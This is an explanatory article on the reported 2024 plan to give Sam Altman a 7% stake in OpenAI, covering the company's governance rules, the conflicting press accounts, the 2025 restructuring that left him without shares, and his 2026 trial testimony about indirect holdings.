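# The reported 7% OpenAI stake for Sam Altman and what came of it

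## Why Altman held no shares in OpenAI

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman helped found it in 2015 and has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after its board dismissed him. Founders who run technology companies usually own a good part of them, but Altman held no shares in OpenAI. This unusual arrangement grew out of the company's legal structure. In September 2024, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that he might receive shares, and Bloomberg put the stake at 7% of the company.

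An equity stake is a share of a company's ownership. Its worth depends on the company's valuation, which is the price investors put on the whole company when they buy into it. In June 2023, Fortune gave OpenAI's valuation as $27 billion (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). At that valuation, 1% of an ordinary company would be worth $270 million on paper. When a company raises money by issuing new shares to others, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. For example, someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it, but only 8% after the company sells 25 new shares. A percentage stake in a company that keeps raising billions is therefore hard to interpret without a date. The owner may still be richer after dilution, because new investors often pay more per share than earlier ones did.

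### A nonprofit with a company inside it

Altman held no shares at first because OpenAI had none. He, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others set it up as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must spend its money on its stated purpose. They worried that Google, which had bought the leading laboratory, DeepMind, would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former employees opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, collects much of the early record. In 2017 Altman explained the nonprofit form by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." In a 2015 email, however, he had also written that while the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, the people building it would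 get "startup-like compensation if it works."

Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, which was not enough once OpenAI's researchers concluded that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors put in money and employees received interests resembling startup shares, but each holder's return had a ceiling, which OpenAI negotiated in advance. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything the stake earned beyond that went to the nonprofit.

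OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It also loosened the cap. *Non-profit motives*, an article on the company's governance, reports that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the cap doubles in about four years.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership throughout. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake, and the paperwork opened with a large purple box stating this. The structure did not bar Altman from holding a stake, since he was an employee of the partnership and employees could hold interests in it. Any obstacle came from his seat on the nonprofit's board.

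### The rule on directors' stakes

A director of OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to ask whether money paid to investors would serve the mission better elsewhere, but a director with a stake in the company gains from those payments. To keep people with both interests from running the board, OpenAI set two limits in its 2019 announcement. Only "a minority of board members" could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. And only directors without stakes, whom corporate lawyers call disinterested directors, could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and employees.

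Because Altman held no equity, he counted toward the board's majority of disinterested directors, even though he was also chief executive. If he had taken equity, that majority would have had one fewer member.

Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a stake, so whether Altman could have held one depends on the size of the board and on who else had one. In March 2019 OpenAI named eight directors, including three employees: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. (TechCrunch's list that month had one different outside director but the same total.) A minority of eight is at most three, so all three employees could have held stakes without breaking the rule. Brockman testified in 2026 that he received a stake when OpenAI created the for-profit arm, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, an account of his evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

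But the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of the outside directors, was among the first investors. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a foundation's investment counted as its founder's stake. If it did, giving stakes to all three employees would have meant that four of the eight directors held one, which is no longer a minority.

The board then changed size several times. By November 2023 it had six members, three of them co-founders. At the end of that year, after the crisis over Altman's dismissal, OpenAI reported three voting directors, all independent, in its tax return, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Altman had returned to his job but not to the board, so a rule about directors did not apply to him during that time. In the next year's return, OpenAI reported nine voting directors, made up of Altman and eight independent directors.

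| Date | Voting directors | Most who could hold stakes under the 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 |
| November 2023, before Altman's dismissal | 6 | 2 |
| End of 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 9 | 4 |

If Brockman and Sutskever both held stakes, giving Altman one could have left the six-member board without a majority of disinterested directors. The nine-member board in place in the months after the 7% reports would have kept that majority, with eight disinterested directors and one interested one.

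The rule therefore helps explain why Altman held no shares, but it did not clearly require him to hold none. It did not bar the chief executive by name, and for most of the period there seems to have been room for one more person with a stake. By not taking one, Altman left that room to colleagues. He also remained eligible to vote on conflicts between investors and the mission, which a chief executive with a stake could not have done. This second advantage is an inference from the wording of the rule and may not have influenced his decision.

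### What Altman said about it

Altman did give the board as a reason. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he pointed out that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that he sat on its board. Robison, paraphrasing him, reported that he had initially chosen to hold no stake in order to keep a majority of the board independent of the company. This fits the written evidence he had just given a Senate subcommittee. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) listed five provisions that kept OpenAI to its mission. The fourth was a majority-independent board, and Altman added, "Independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI."

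Altman also said he did not need the money. He had founded Loopt, a social networking company, and later been president of Y Combinator, an investment firm that backs very young companies in exchange for small stakes. He said at the conference that the idea of having enough money was hard to get across to other people. Running OpenAI, he said, brought him a "selfish benefit" in the form of impact, a place in interesting conversations and an interesting life. He had wondered about taking a single share so that people would stop asking. The only financial interest he acknowledged was an "immaterial" one through Y Combinator.

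His mentor Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, had given The New York Times two explanations that March. Graham said that many people work for something other than money once they have enough of it, and that Altman also "likes power." Neither motive required a stake, and Altman's power at OpenAI came from his job and his board seat.

The "enough money" explanation leaves out that Altman cared how the equity was split, at least on his colleagues' behalf. In 2017, two years before the capped-profit company existed, the founders negotiated over a possible for-profit arm and how to divide it. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told a jury that he had been frustrated by Musk's proposals, which he thought gave the other founders too little credit for their work, and that he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. He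 also testified that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million of his own money when it started.

Altman gave the best-known statement of the third reason, that he loved the work, at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. After asking witnesses how they would regulate AI, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana remarked that Altman must make a lot of money. Altman said no. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record, quotes him as adding, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy asked if that was really true, and Altman said yes. When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman replied, "I'm doing this because I love it."

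Altman's statement about equity was short and unqualified. He mentioned his Y Combinator interest five weeks later, at the conference. Musk's lawyer pressed him on the earlier omission at the 2026 trial, according to Yellow's *Altman Concedes Indirect OpenAI Stake At Federal Trial*.

The remark about health insurance was a joke with some truth in it. US nonprofits must disclose their leaders' pay in an annual tax return, including pay from related companies, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of such returns, has the figures:

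| Year | Reportable pay | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

Press accounts of Altman's salary differ because they use different years and count different kinds of pay. The $76,001 that Fortune (2024) reported is his total for 2023, while the figure of about $66,000 is his reportable pay for 2024, which excludes other compensation. All of it came from companies related to the nonprofit. Both figures were low for OpenAI. Sutskever received $322,201 in 2023, more than four times Altman's total that year.

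### Why investors wanted a different structure

That dismissal showed investors how little say they had. The nonprofit's directors owed investors no duty to protect their money, and they removed the head of a company in which Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion. Employees protested and Altman returned, but Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) says questions about governance shadowed his fundraising from then on.

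Investors also had reason to dislike the cap. A cap of 100 times the investment matters little to someone who buys in early at a low price. It matters more to later investors, whose caps OpenAI had said it expected to set lower, and any cap makes an interest harder to price than a plain share. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on the cap's removal. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, describes terms that let investors in the two latest rounds reclaim up to $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI had not shed nonprofit control by certain deadlines. These terms are known from press reports, not from published contracts.

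OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI's current description, *Our structure*, emphasizes that a public benefit corporation has to advance its mission and consider everyone with an interest in it. The signatories of the open letter stressed the duty to shareholders. The nonprofit's directors could put the mission first even if the company never made a profit, and state attorneys general could hold them to it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and it is the shareholders who can sue over how they strike the balance.

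Altman's lack of shares had also become a complaint among investors, who generally want a chief executive to gain and lose along with them. "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest," the venture capitalist Andy Harrison told Fortune (2024). At a staff meeting in September 2024, Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly said that OpenAI's investors had raised this concern; Quartz took the account from CNBC, which relied on an unnamed person. A year earlier, Altman's lack of shares had reassured a Senate subcommittee. The restructuring would also call into question the original reason he held none. The 2019 rule protected a nonprofit board from its own company's investors, and as late as April 2025 OpenAI had not said publicly whether the new corporation would keep a majority-independent board.

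## What was reported in September 2024 and how OpenAI answered

At a staff meeting in the late summer of 2024, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025. Hays (2024) reported this on September 13 in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change*, citing two people familiar with the meeting. The article did not mention shares for Altman, which became news twelve days later.

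### The reports

Reuters published the first report on Wednesday, September 25. Hu and Cai (2024) reported in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* that OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation. The nonprofit's board would lose control of the business, though the nonprofit would keep a minority stake. They wrote that Altman "will also receive equity for the first time." They attributed all of this to people who asked for anonymity because the matter was private, and said it was unclear how much equity Altman would get.

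That "will" was more definite than the rest of the article. Lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan, the timetable was uncertain, and the nonprofit's nine directors had to approve any change to the corporate structure.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (2024) then added a figure, reporting that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman, according to people familiar with the matter. The version of Bloomberg's story printed at length in The Irish Times credits Reuters with the earlier report and mentions Thursday's staff meeting as still to come, so the figure was probably public by Wednesday night.

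The 7% figure comes from Bloomberg, which attributed it to unnamed people. Hu and Cai reported no figure, and neither did Axios, which had its own source. Axios' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit structure as it finalizes funding deal* (2024) reported that the board was considering whether to award Altman equity at all and had not adopted a final restructuring plan.

Bloomberg was also more careful about the grant than its headline suggests. In the Irish Times version of the story, the stake was "still under negotiation and could change or not materialise." Some later coverage dropped this caution. The line under the headline of NDTV's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Fortune May Hit $10 Billion If He Gets Stake* says that if the fundraising succeeds, Altman "will end up with a 7% stake," though the article itself treats the stake as a second condition.

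### What 7% would have been worth

OpenAI was then trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. At that valuation, the stake comes to:

0.07 × $150 billion = $10.5 billion

Quartz published the same calculation. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit entity, 7% stake for Sam Altman* (2024), a version of the Bloomberg story, cites a looser estimate from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index that the new valuation and the stake together could add more than $10 billion to Altman's net worth.

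The $150 billion is the value of the whole company, not Altman's grant. Hu and Cai write that Altman would receive equity in the for-profit company, "which could be worth $150 billion after the restructuring." A reader who takes "which" to refer to the equity would think the grant is about 14 times larger than it is.

Even the $10.5 billion figure was hypothetical. In a follow-up for Reuters, *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*, Hu (2024) noted that the $150 billion valuation depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring and removing the cap on investors' returns. If the restructuring failed, the new company in which Altman was supposed to own shares would not exist either.

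The percentage was ambiguous too, because Bloomberg did not specify whether the 7% was a share of the company before or after the new investment. Suppose the $150 billion included the $6.5 billion of new money. The company without that money was then worth $143.5 billion, and 7% of it was worth about $10.0 billion. Dilution would have reduced Altman's 7% to about 6.7% once the new investors had their shares. Now suppose the $150 billion did not include the new money. The company would be worth $156.5 billion after the round, and a full 7% of that is about $11.0 billion. So this one missing detail could move the value of the stake by more than $900 million. (The dilution might also have come later than the investment, since Hu and Cai described the round as convertible debt, meaning loans that turn into shares.)

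Other missing terms mattered more. None of the reports specified:

- What kind of award it was. Shares have their full value from the start, while an option only lets its holder buy shares later at a set price. If OpenAI's value had risen from $150 billion to $200 billion with no dilution, 7% in shares would have been worth $14 billion. An option to buy the same 7% at the old price would have been worth $3.5 billion to exercise.
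- What Altman would pay, if anything.
- How the award would vest, meaning how long Altman would have to stay, or what targets OpenAI would have to reach, before the shares were his to keep.
- What votes came with it. Companies can issue shares with many votes each or with none, so 7% of the ownership need not mean 7% of the votes.
- Whose ownership would shrink to make room for it. If OpenAI issued new shares to bring Altman to 7%, an investor with 10% of the company would drop to 9.3%.

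Without these terms, $10.5 billion is best read as the value of 7% of the company in fully owned shares at the price investors were discussing, not as an estimate of what Altman would have received.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI first responded on September 25, when a spokesperson told Reuters that the company remained "focused on building AI that benefits everyone," that it was working with its board, and that the nonprofit would continue to exist. The statement did not address equity. Bloomberg received part of it, and OpenAI's representatives declined to comment further.

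The statement OpenAI sent out on September 26 was almost the same as one Hays had published on September 13, when the question was about the corporate structure and nobody had reported a stake. OpenAI added only that it had shared this before. Because OpenAI had not written the statement in response to the reported stake, readers can infer little from what the spokesperson left out.

Altman spoke that Thursday at a technology conference in Turin. The day before, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and two research leaders had announced that they were leaving, and Altman denied that their departures were related to the restructuring. "Most of the stuff I saw was also just totally wrong," he added, but Newsday noted that he did not elaborate. He was talking about the departures and the restructuring, so the remark is a weak denial of the stake. He also confirmed that the board had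 been considering a restructuring for about a year.

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, gave the clearest answer the same day, and he gave it under his own name, unlike the sources for the Reuters and Bloomberg reports. He confirmed that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, "but no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made." NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*, a CNBC story, has his full statement.

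Altman gave his own answer to employees at a video meeting late on Thursday, and people who heard it described it to reporters. One attendee told CNBC that Altman denied there were plans to give him a "giant equity stake" and called that information "just not true." The attendee also quoted him as saying of a possible stake, "There are no current plans here." According to the technology news site The Information, as cited by Quartz, he also called the report of a 7% stake "ludicrous" and said the number was too high. If that account is right, he was rejecting Bloomberg's figure specifically.

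At this meeting, Altman and Friar passed on investors' concerns about Altman's lack of shares. A source gave Fortune a more combative version of what he told the staff. Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024) reported in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* that investors were "pushing hard" for Altman to have a personal stake and that he was pushing back. The source said Altman replied that people who did not understand the motivation of getting to helpful AGI sooner should not be investing. On this account, the idea came from investors and Altman was resisting it, but the account is anonymous and describes what Altman told his own employees about himself.

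When Fortune asked about equity for a September 27 story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred the magazine to Taylor's statement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). That statement left open the possibility of a grant, so it was more cautious than Altman's comment to staff that there were no current plans for one.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Altman's remarks contradicted the reports of a 7% stake. Whether they did depends on which claim is meant, because the board may have discussed equity without anyone proposing 7%, or someone may have proposed 7% without it becoming a plan.

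| Account | Was equity discussed? | Was 7% discussed? | Was there a plan to grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, from unnamed people | Yes | Amount unclear | Altman "will" receive equity, under a restructuring plan still in progress |
| Bloomberg, from unnamed people | Yes | Yes | Under negotiation, might not happen |
| Axios, from one unnamed person | Yes, by the board | No figure given | Board still considering whether to award any |
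| Taylor, on the record | Yes, by the board | "No specific figures" | No decisions |
| Altman to staff, through people who heard him | Investors had raised it | "Ludicrous," too high | "No current plans" |

The best-supported of the three claims is that people at OpenAI discussed equity for Altman, because Taylor confirmed it on the record. He did not say when the board's discussions took place or who started them. Altman is not reported to have denied the claim, and he and Friar both acknowledged that investors had brought the subject up.

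The accounts conflict over the 7%. Taylor said no figures had been discussed but did not say by whom. His sentence starts with the board's discussions, so he probably meant the board. Bloomberg had reported that "OpenAI" was discussing the stake, which could also mean executives, lawyers or investors negotiating on the company's behalf. The accounts can both be true if some of those people talked about 7% and the number never reached the directors. This is plausible because Hu and Cai reported that lawyers and shareholders were still working on the restructuring, though they did not report that those talks covered the size of Altman's stake. If Taylor meant that nobody at OpenAI had discussed any figure, then either he or Bloomberg's sources were wrong, and nothing published that week shows which.

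Altman's reported objection does not show whether anyone had suggested a 7% stake either. He may have called the figure ludicrous because no one had suggested it, or because someone had and he thought it was far too much.

The 7% figure itself is also weak evidence of a real proposal. Jody Thelander, who runs a firm that collects data on pay at private companies, told Goldman and colleagues that male founders who have raised more than $90 million own a median of about 6.5% of their companies. A figure close to that could have come from a real proposal or from someone's general sense of what a founder ought to have.

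Later coverage repeated the 7% figure, which made it look better established than it was. On September 30, after both denials, Goldman and colleagues still called a 7% stake the plan "currently under consideration," without citing their own source for the number. NDTV and Quartz used it in their calculations. The figure in these reports could all have come from the people who spoke to Bloomberg, so the reports add little evidence that anyone at OpenAI had discussed 7%.

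Altman and Bloomberg disagreed less than it first appears about whether there was a plan. Bloomberg had described a negotiation that might not lead to a deal. While it was under way, Altman could truthfully tell his staff that there was no current plan, and his denial of a "giant" stake did not rule out a smaller one. A former OpenAI employee suggested to Goldman and colleagues that Altman might be waiting for the new structure to settle before letting the board and shareholders decide what to offer him. This was a guess, but it fits what Altman reportedly said.

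The Reuters report that Altman "will" receive equity is harder to reconcile with the denials. If the board had decided nothing, as Taylor said, nobody could have known that yet. Hu and Cai's sources may have been describing a draft of the restructuring that gave Altman shares, or saying what they expected the board to approve. In either case, they would have been right that a grant was under consideration but premature in treating it as certain.

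If everyone was telling the truth, the simplest explanation is that investors wanted Altman to own part of the company, the board had discussed it without deciding, and someone involved in the negotiations had 7% in mind. Only Bloomberg's sources support the last part. Altman received no shares when the restructuring closed in October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS, a payments news site. That outcome is equally consistent with OpenAI having dropped a 7% proposal and with there never having been one.

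## How ownership was divided in October 2025 and what Altman holds

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit still controlled the business, though the plan Reuters had described a year earlier would have ended that control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit held shares in it and funded charitable work. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

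The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. State attorneys general oversee charities and can go to court if one gives up its assets for too little. Delaware's attorney general eventually issued a "statement of no objection" to the revised plan. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, said his office would not oppose it in court, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025).

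The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. Investors and employees exchanged their capped-profit interests for ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, the company that now runs the business. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

### Who owned what

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, with the rest going to employees and other investors. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, put the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion in his announcement of the closing (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), and Nolan put Microsoft's at around $135 billion. Both figures imply a valuation of $500 billion. For Microsoft:

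$135 billion ÷ 0.27 = $500 billion

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | $235 billion |

The last group includes many current and former OpenAI employees. Josh Achiam, the company's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Brockman's stake was far larger.

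The Foundation can control OpenAI Group with about a quarter of the shares because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. It will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

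### No stake for Altman

On the day of the closing, OpenAI said Altman would not get a stake in the restructured company. The Reuters story by Sophia, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake in newly restructured firm*, is one sentence long and gives no reason. Taylor did not mention Altman's shares in his announcement.

OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general before the closing, but there is no sign in their statements, as Nolan reported them, that either state forbade a grant to Altman. The concessions Bonta listed for Fortune concerned the use of charitable assets, safety and OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. Neither his statement nor the Delaware announcement mentions shares for executives, though Bonta was summarizing the terms rather than listing all of them.

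A grant could still have made the negotiations harder, because it would have diluted the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI had given Altman enough new shares at the closing to bring him to 7%, and the company had still been worth $500 billion, the Foundation's stake would have dropped from 26% to about 24.2%, a loss of about $9 billion. An attorney general trying to protect a charity's assets would probably have asked what the charity got in return. It is not known whether this affected OpenAI's decision.

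The reason Altman gave in 2023, that he sat on the nonprofit's board, also still applied. He was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company as well. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman could fire himself, given that the Foundation oversees the company's chief executive. Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Owning shares would have added a financial conflict to these overlapping roles.

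OpenAI's statement covered only what Altman received in the recapitalization. It did not rule out a later grant, and he still had a small financial interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

### What 7% would have been worth later

OpenAI's valuation had risen to $852 billion by the time of the trial in May 2026, according to KTVU. At that valuation, a 7% stake, the size reported in 2024, would have been worth about $60 billion, one of the largest personal fortunes in technology.

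| Date | Valuation | Value of a 7% stake |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $150 billion, under discussion | $10.5 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $35 billion |
| May 2026 | $852 billion | About $60 billion |

Each row assumes that Altman owned exactly 7% on that date. If he had received the stake in 2024, his percentage would have fallen as OpenAI issued shares to new investors. Suppose it had issued one new share for every four that already existed. That is a dilution of 20%, and the 2026 figure becomes:

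7% × 0.8 = 5.6%

5.6% × $852 billion = $47.7 billion

Dilution on that scale would have cost Altman about $12 billion compared with keeping the full 7%. He would still have had more than four times the $10.5 billion the stake was worth on paper in 2024.

The Foundation's holdings give a rough idea of how much dilution happened after the recapitalization. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury in May 2026 that the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets. Even if all of this was OpenAI shares, it was only about 23.5% of the company, down from 26%. A 7% stake diluted by the same proportion would have shrunk to about 6.3%, worth about $54 billion. It could be worth several billion dollars less, because Eddy's figure was rounded and may have included the Foundation's rights to further shares.

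### Altman's interest through Y Combinator

Altman's remaining interest in OpenAI comes from a Y Combinator fund that invested in the company. Investors in a fund own part of the fund rather than the shares it holds, and they gain if it sells those shares for more than it paid. The fund's managers normally decide how to vote the shares and when to sell them.

To find the size of an indirect interest, multiply the person's share of the fund by the fund's share of the company. With made-up numbers, someone who owns 2% of a fund that owns 0.5% of OpenAI has an indirect interest of:

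0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

At a valuation of $852 billion, this would be worth about $85 million before the fund's fees. Altman's interest could be much smaller or larger than that. He called it "immaterial" in 2023 and a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" in a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, as Dina reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second to its mission* (2026). Neither description gives a percentage or a dollar amount, and even a tiny percentage of a company this valuable can be a lot of money.

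The recapitalization may have made the interest more valuable. If the fund held a capped-profit interest until October 2025, it would have exchanged it for ordinary shares, whose returns are uncapped. Altman could then have gained from the restructuring without receiving any shares, though the gain would probably be very small compared with a 7% grant.

While OpenAI was considering its move to a for-profit structure, Altman disclosed that he had also held a small indirect stake through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and had since sold it. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims*, a short summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the disclosure but does not date the sale. If Altman still had the Sequoia stake in June 2023, when he acknowledged only his interest through Y Combinator, his disclosure then was incomplete.

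Owning the OpenAI Startup Fund did not give Altman a share of OpenAI, because the fund invests in other companies. Rude Vulture reported pre-trial testimony that Altman owned the fund and that OpenAI's directors were surprised to learn it. They found out after one of them, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about possible conflicts of interest at a gathering of entrepreneurs and investors.

Altman also testified that he had given early employees equity he owned, worth "a multiple of" the $3.75 million he donated when OpenAI started. Bloomberg does not specify which company the equity was in. If he gave it away before 2019, it cannot have been in OpenAI, which had no equity then.

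### What Altman said in court

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt with OpenAI* (2026).

Testifying in Oakland on May 12, 2026, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund. In 2023 he had told a Senate subcommittee, "I have no equity in OpenAI," without mentioning the fund. Molo suggested that he had misled the senators, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

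Altman admitted the interest, but Bloomberg, The Mendocino Voice and Tech Brew report no explanation from him for leaving it out in 2023. When Molo questioned his truthfulness more broadly, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

Altman acknowledged his interest in OpenAI at the Bloomberg conference in June 2023, five weeks after the Senate hearing, which makes it less likely that he was trying to hide it. Tech Brew made the interest sound like a discovery from the trial by writing that Altman had told the Senate he had no stake when "it now appears" that he did.

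Altman's Senate answer was still incomplete. It was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name, which is a normal use of the word. But Senator Kennedy had been asking whether Altman made a lot of money, and a listener would probably have concluded that Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI's success. A sentence about the fund would have corrected that impression.

The omission also matters for the 2019 rule on directors' stakes, because OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether an interest held through a fund counted as a stake. If it did, Altman should not have voted on conflicts between investors and the mission while he held such an interest. A very small interest would probably not have changed his vote, but it weakens the claim that he had no financial stake.

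On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal deadlines of two to three years had passed. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court did not decide whether Altman had enriched himself or misled the Senate, or whether he could receive shares in future. Musk said he would appeal.

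### What going public would reveal

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to the news agency AP (2026). US rules let companies submit a draft confidentially so that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can review it before investors see it.

Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns*). In the Vanity Fair interview, he said OpenAI was "not in a rush" to go public and that a nonprofit would still govern it when it did. He confirmed that he still held no direct equity, a choice he had come to regret. As of early December 2026, neither he nor OpenAI had announced an equity grant for him.

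If OpenAI goes ahead with a public offering, it will have to publish a prospectus describing the company to potential investors. A company that starts with a confidential draft must make its filing public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Under the SEC's long-standing rules, the prospectus would have to disclose the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executives, including any awards of shares or options. It would also list the holdings of every director, every top executive and anyone else who owns more than 5% of the company.

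Altman's Y Combinator interest might not appear in that list. The SEC counts people as owners for this purpose if they can vote or sell the shares, or will be able to within 60 days. Someone who has money in a fund but no say over the shares it holds usually does not meet that test. The prospectus could therefore show Altman with no shares even though he would profit if the share price rose.

OpenAI would also have to describe recent transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a direct or indirect material interest. This could cover its deals with companies Altman has invested in. Reuters reported that in May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general who were concerned about Altman's conduct asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before the expected IPO. The SEC declined to comment.

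While OpenAI is private, it can give Altman shares without announcing the grant at the time. Once it is public, he would generally have to report a grant within two business days.

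## How a stake would change a chief executive's incentives

Investors usually want a chief executive to own shares so that they gain and lose together. A chief executive on a fixed salary can chase prestige projects or put off hard decisions and lose little personally. One who owns shares loses money when those choices lower the company's value.

Founders often own equity, and the venture capitalist Karthee Madasamy told Goldman and colleagues that Altman's lack of it was unusual, while the prospect of his getting some was not. He said a founder like Altman would typically still own 7% or more of a company at OpenAI's stage. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. A stake of 7% also looks ordinary next to the pay consultant Jody Thelander's median of about 6.5%.

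Founders' stakes are a better benchmark for the percentage than for the dollar value. Founders usually get their shares when a company is worth almost nothing, and hold them through years when the shares could become worthless. OpenAI would have given Altman 7% of a company that investors were about to value at $150 billion. Most of that grant would have rewarded growth that had already happened. An option to buy shares at the 2024 price would have fitted the investors' argument better, because it would have paid Altman only if the company's value kept rising.

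The only account of Altman's reply comes from an unnamed source. He reportedly said that investors who did not understand the "intrinsic motivation" of getting to helpful AGI faster should not be investing. That answers the worry that he would not work hard enough without shares, but it does not address concerns about safety, because a desire to reach AGI faster is itself a reason to hurry.

Investors therefore have a good argument that a stake would serve their interests. Whether it would also serve OpenAI's mission depends on how often those interests conflict with the mission.

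### What caution would cost

Tracy Barba, who directs venture and equity ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, warned Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders might start to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term consequences for society. OpenAI had created its nonprofit to prevent that. Barba was commenting on the restructuring as well as the stake, and much of her worry would apply whoever ran the company.

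An invented example shows what the stake would add. Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion and delays a model for several months of safety testing. Customers go elsewhere, and the company's value falls by 2%, or $10 billion. A chief executive with 7% of the shares loses:

7% × $10 billion = $700 million

Using the ownership shares from October 2025, and ignoring the dilution that a grant to Altman would cause, the losses are:

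| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with no shares | 0% | Nothing directly |
| Chief executive with a 7% stake | 7% | $700 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $2.6 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $2.7 billion |

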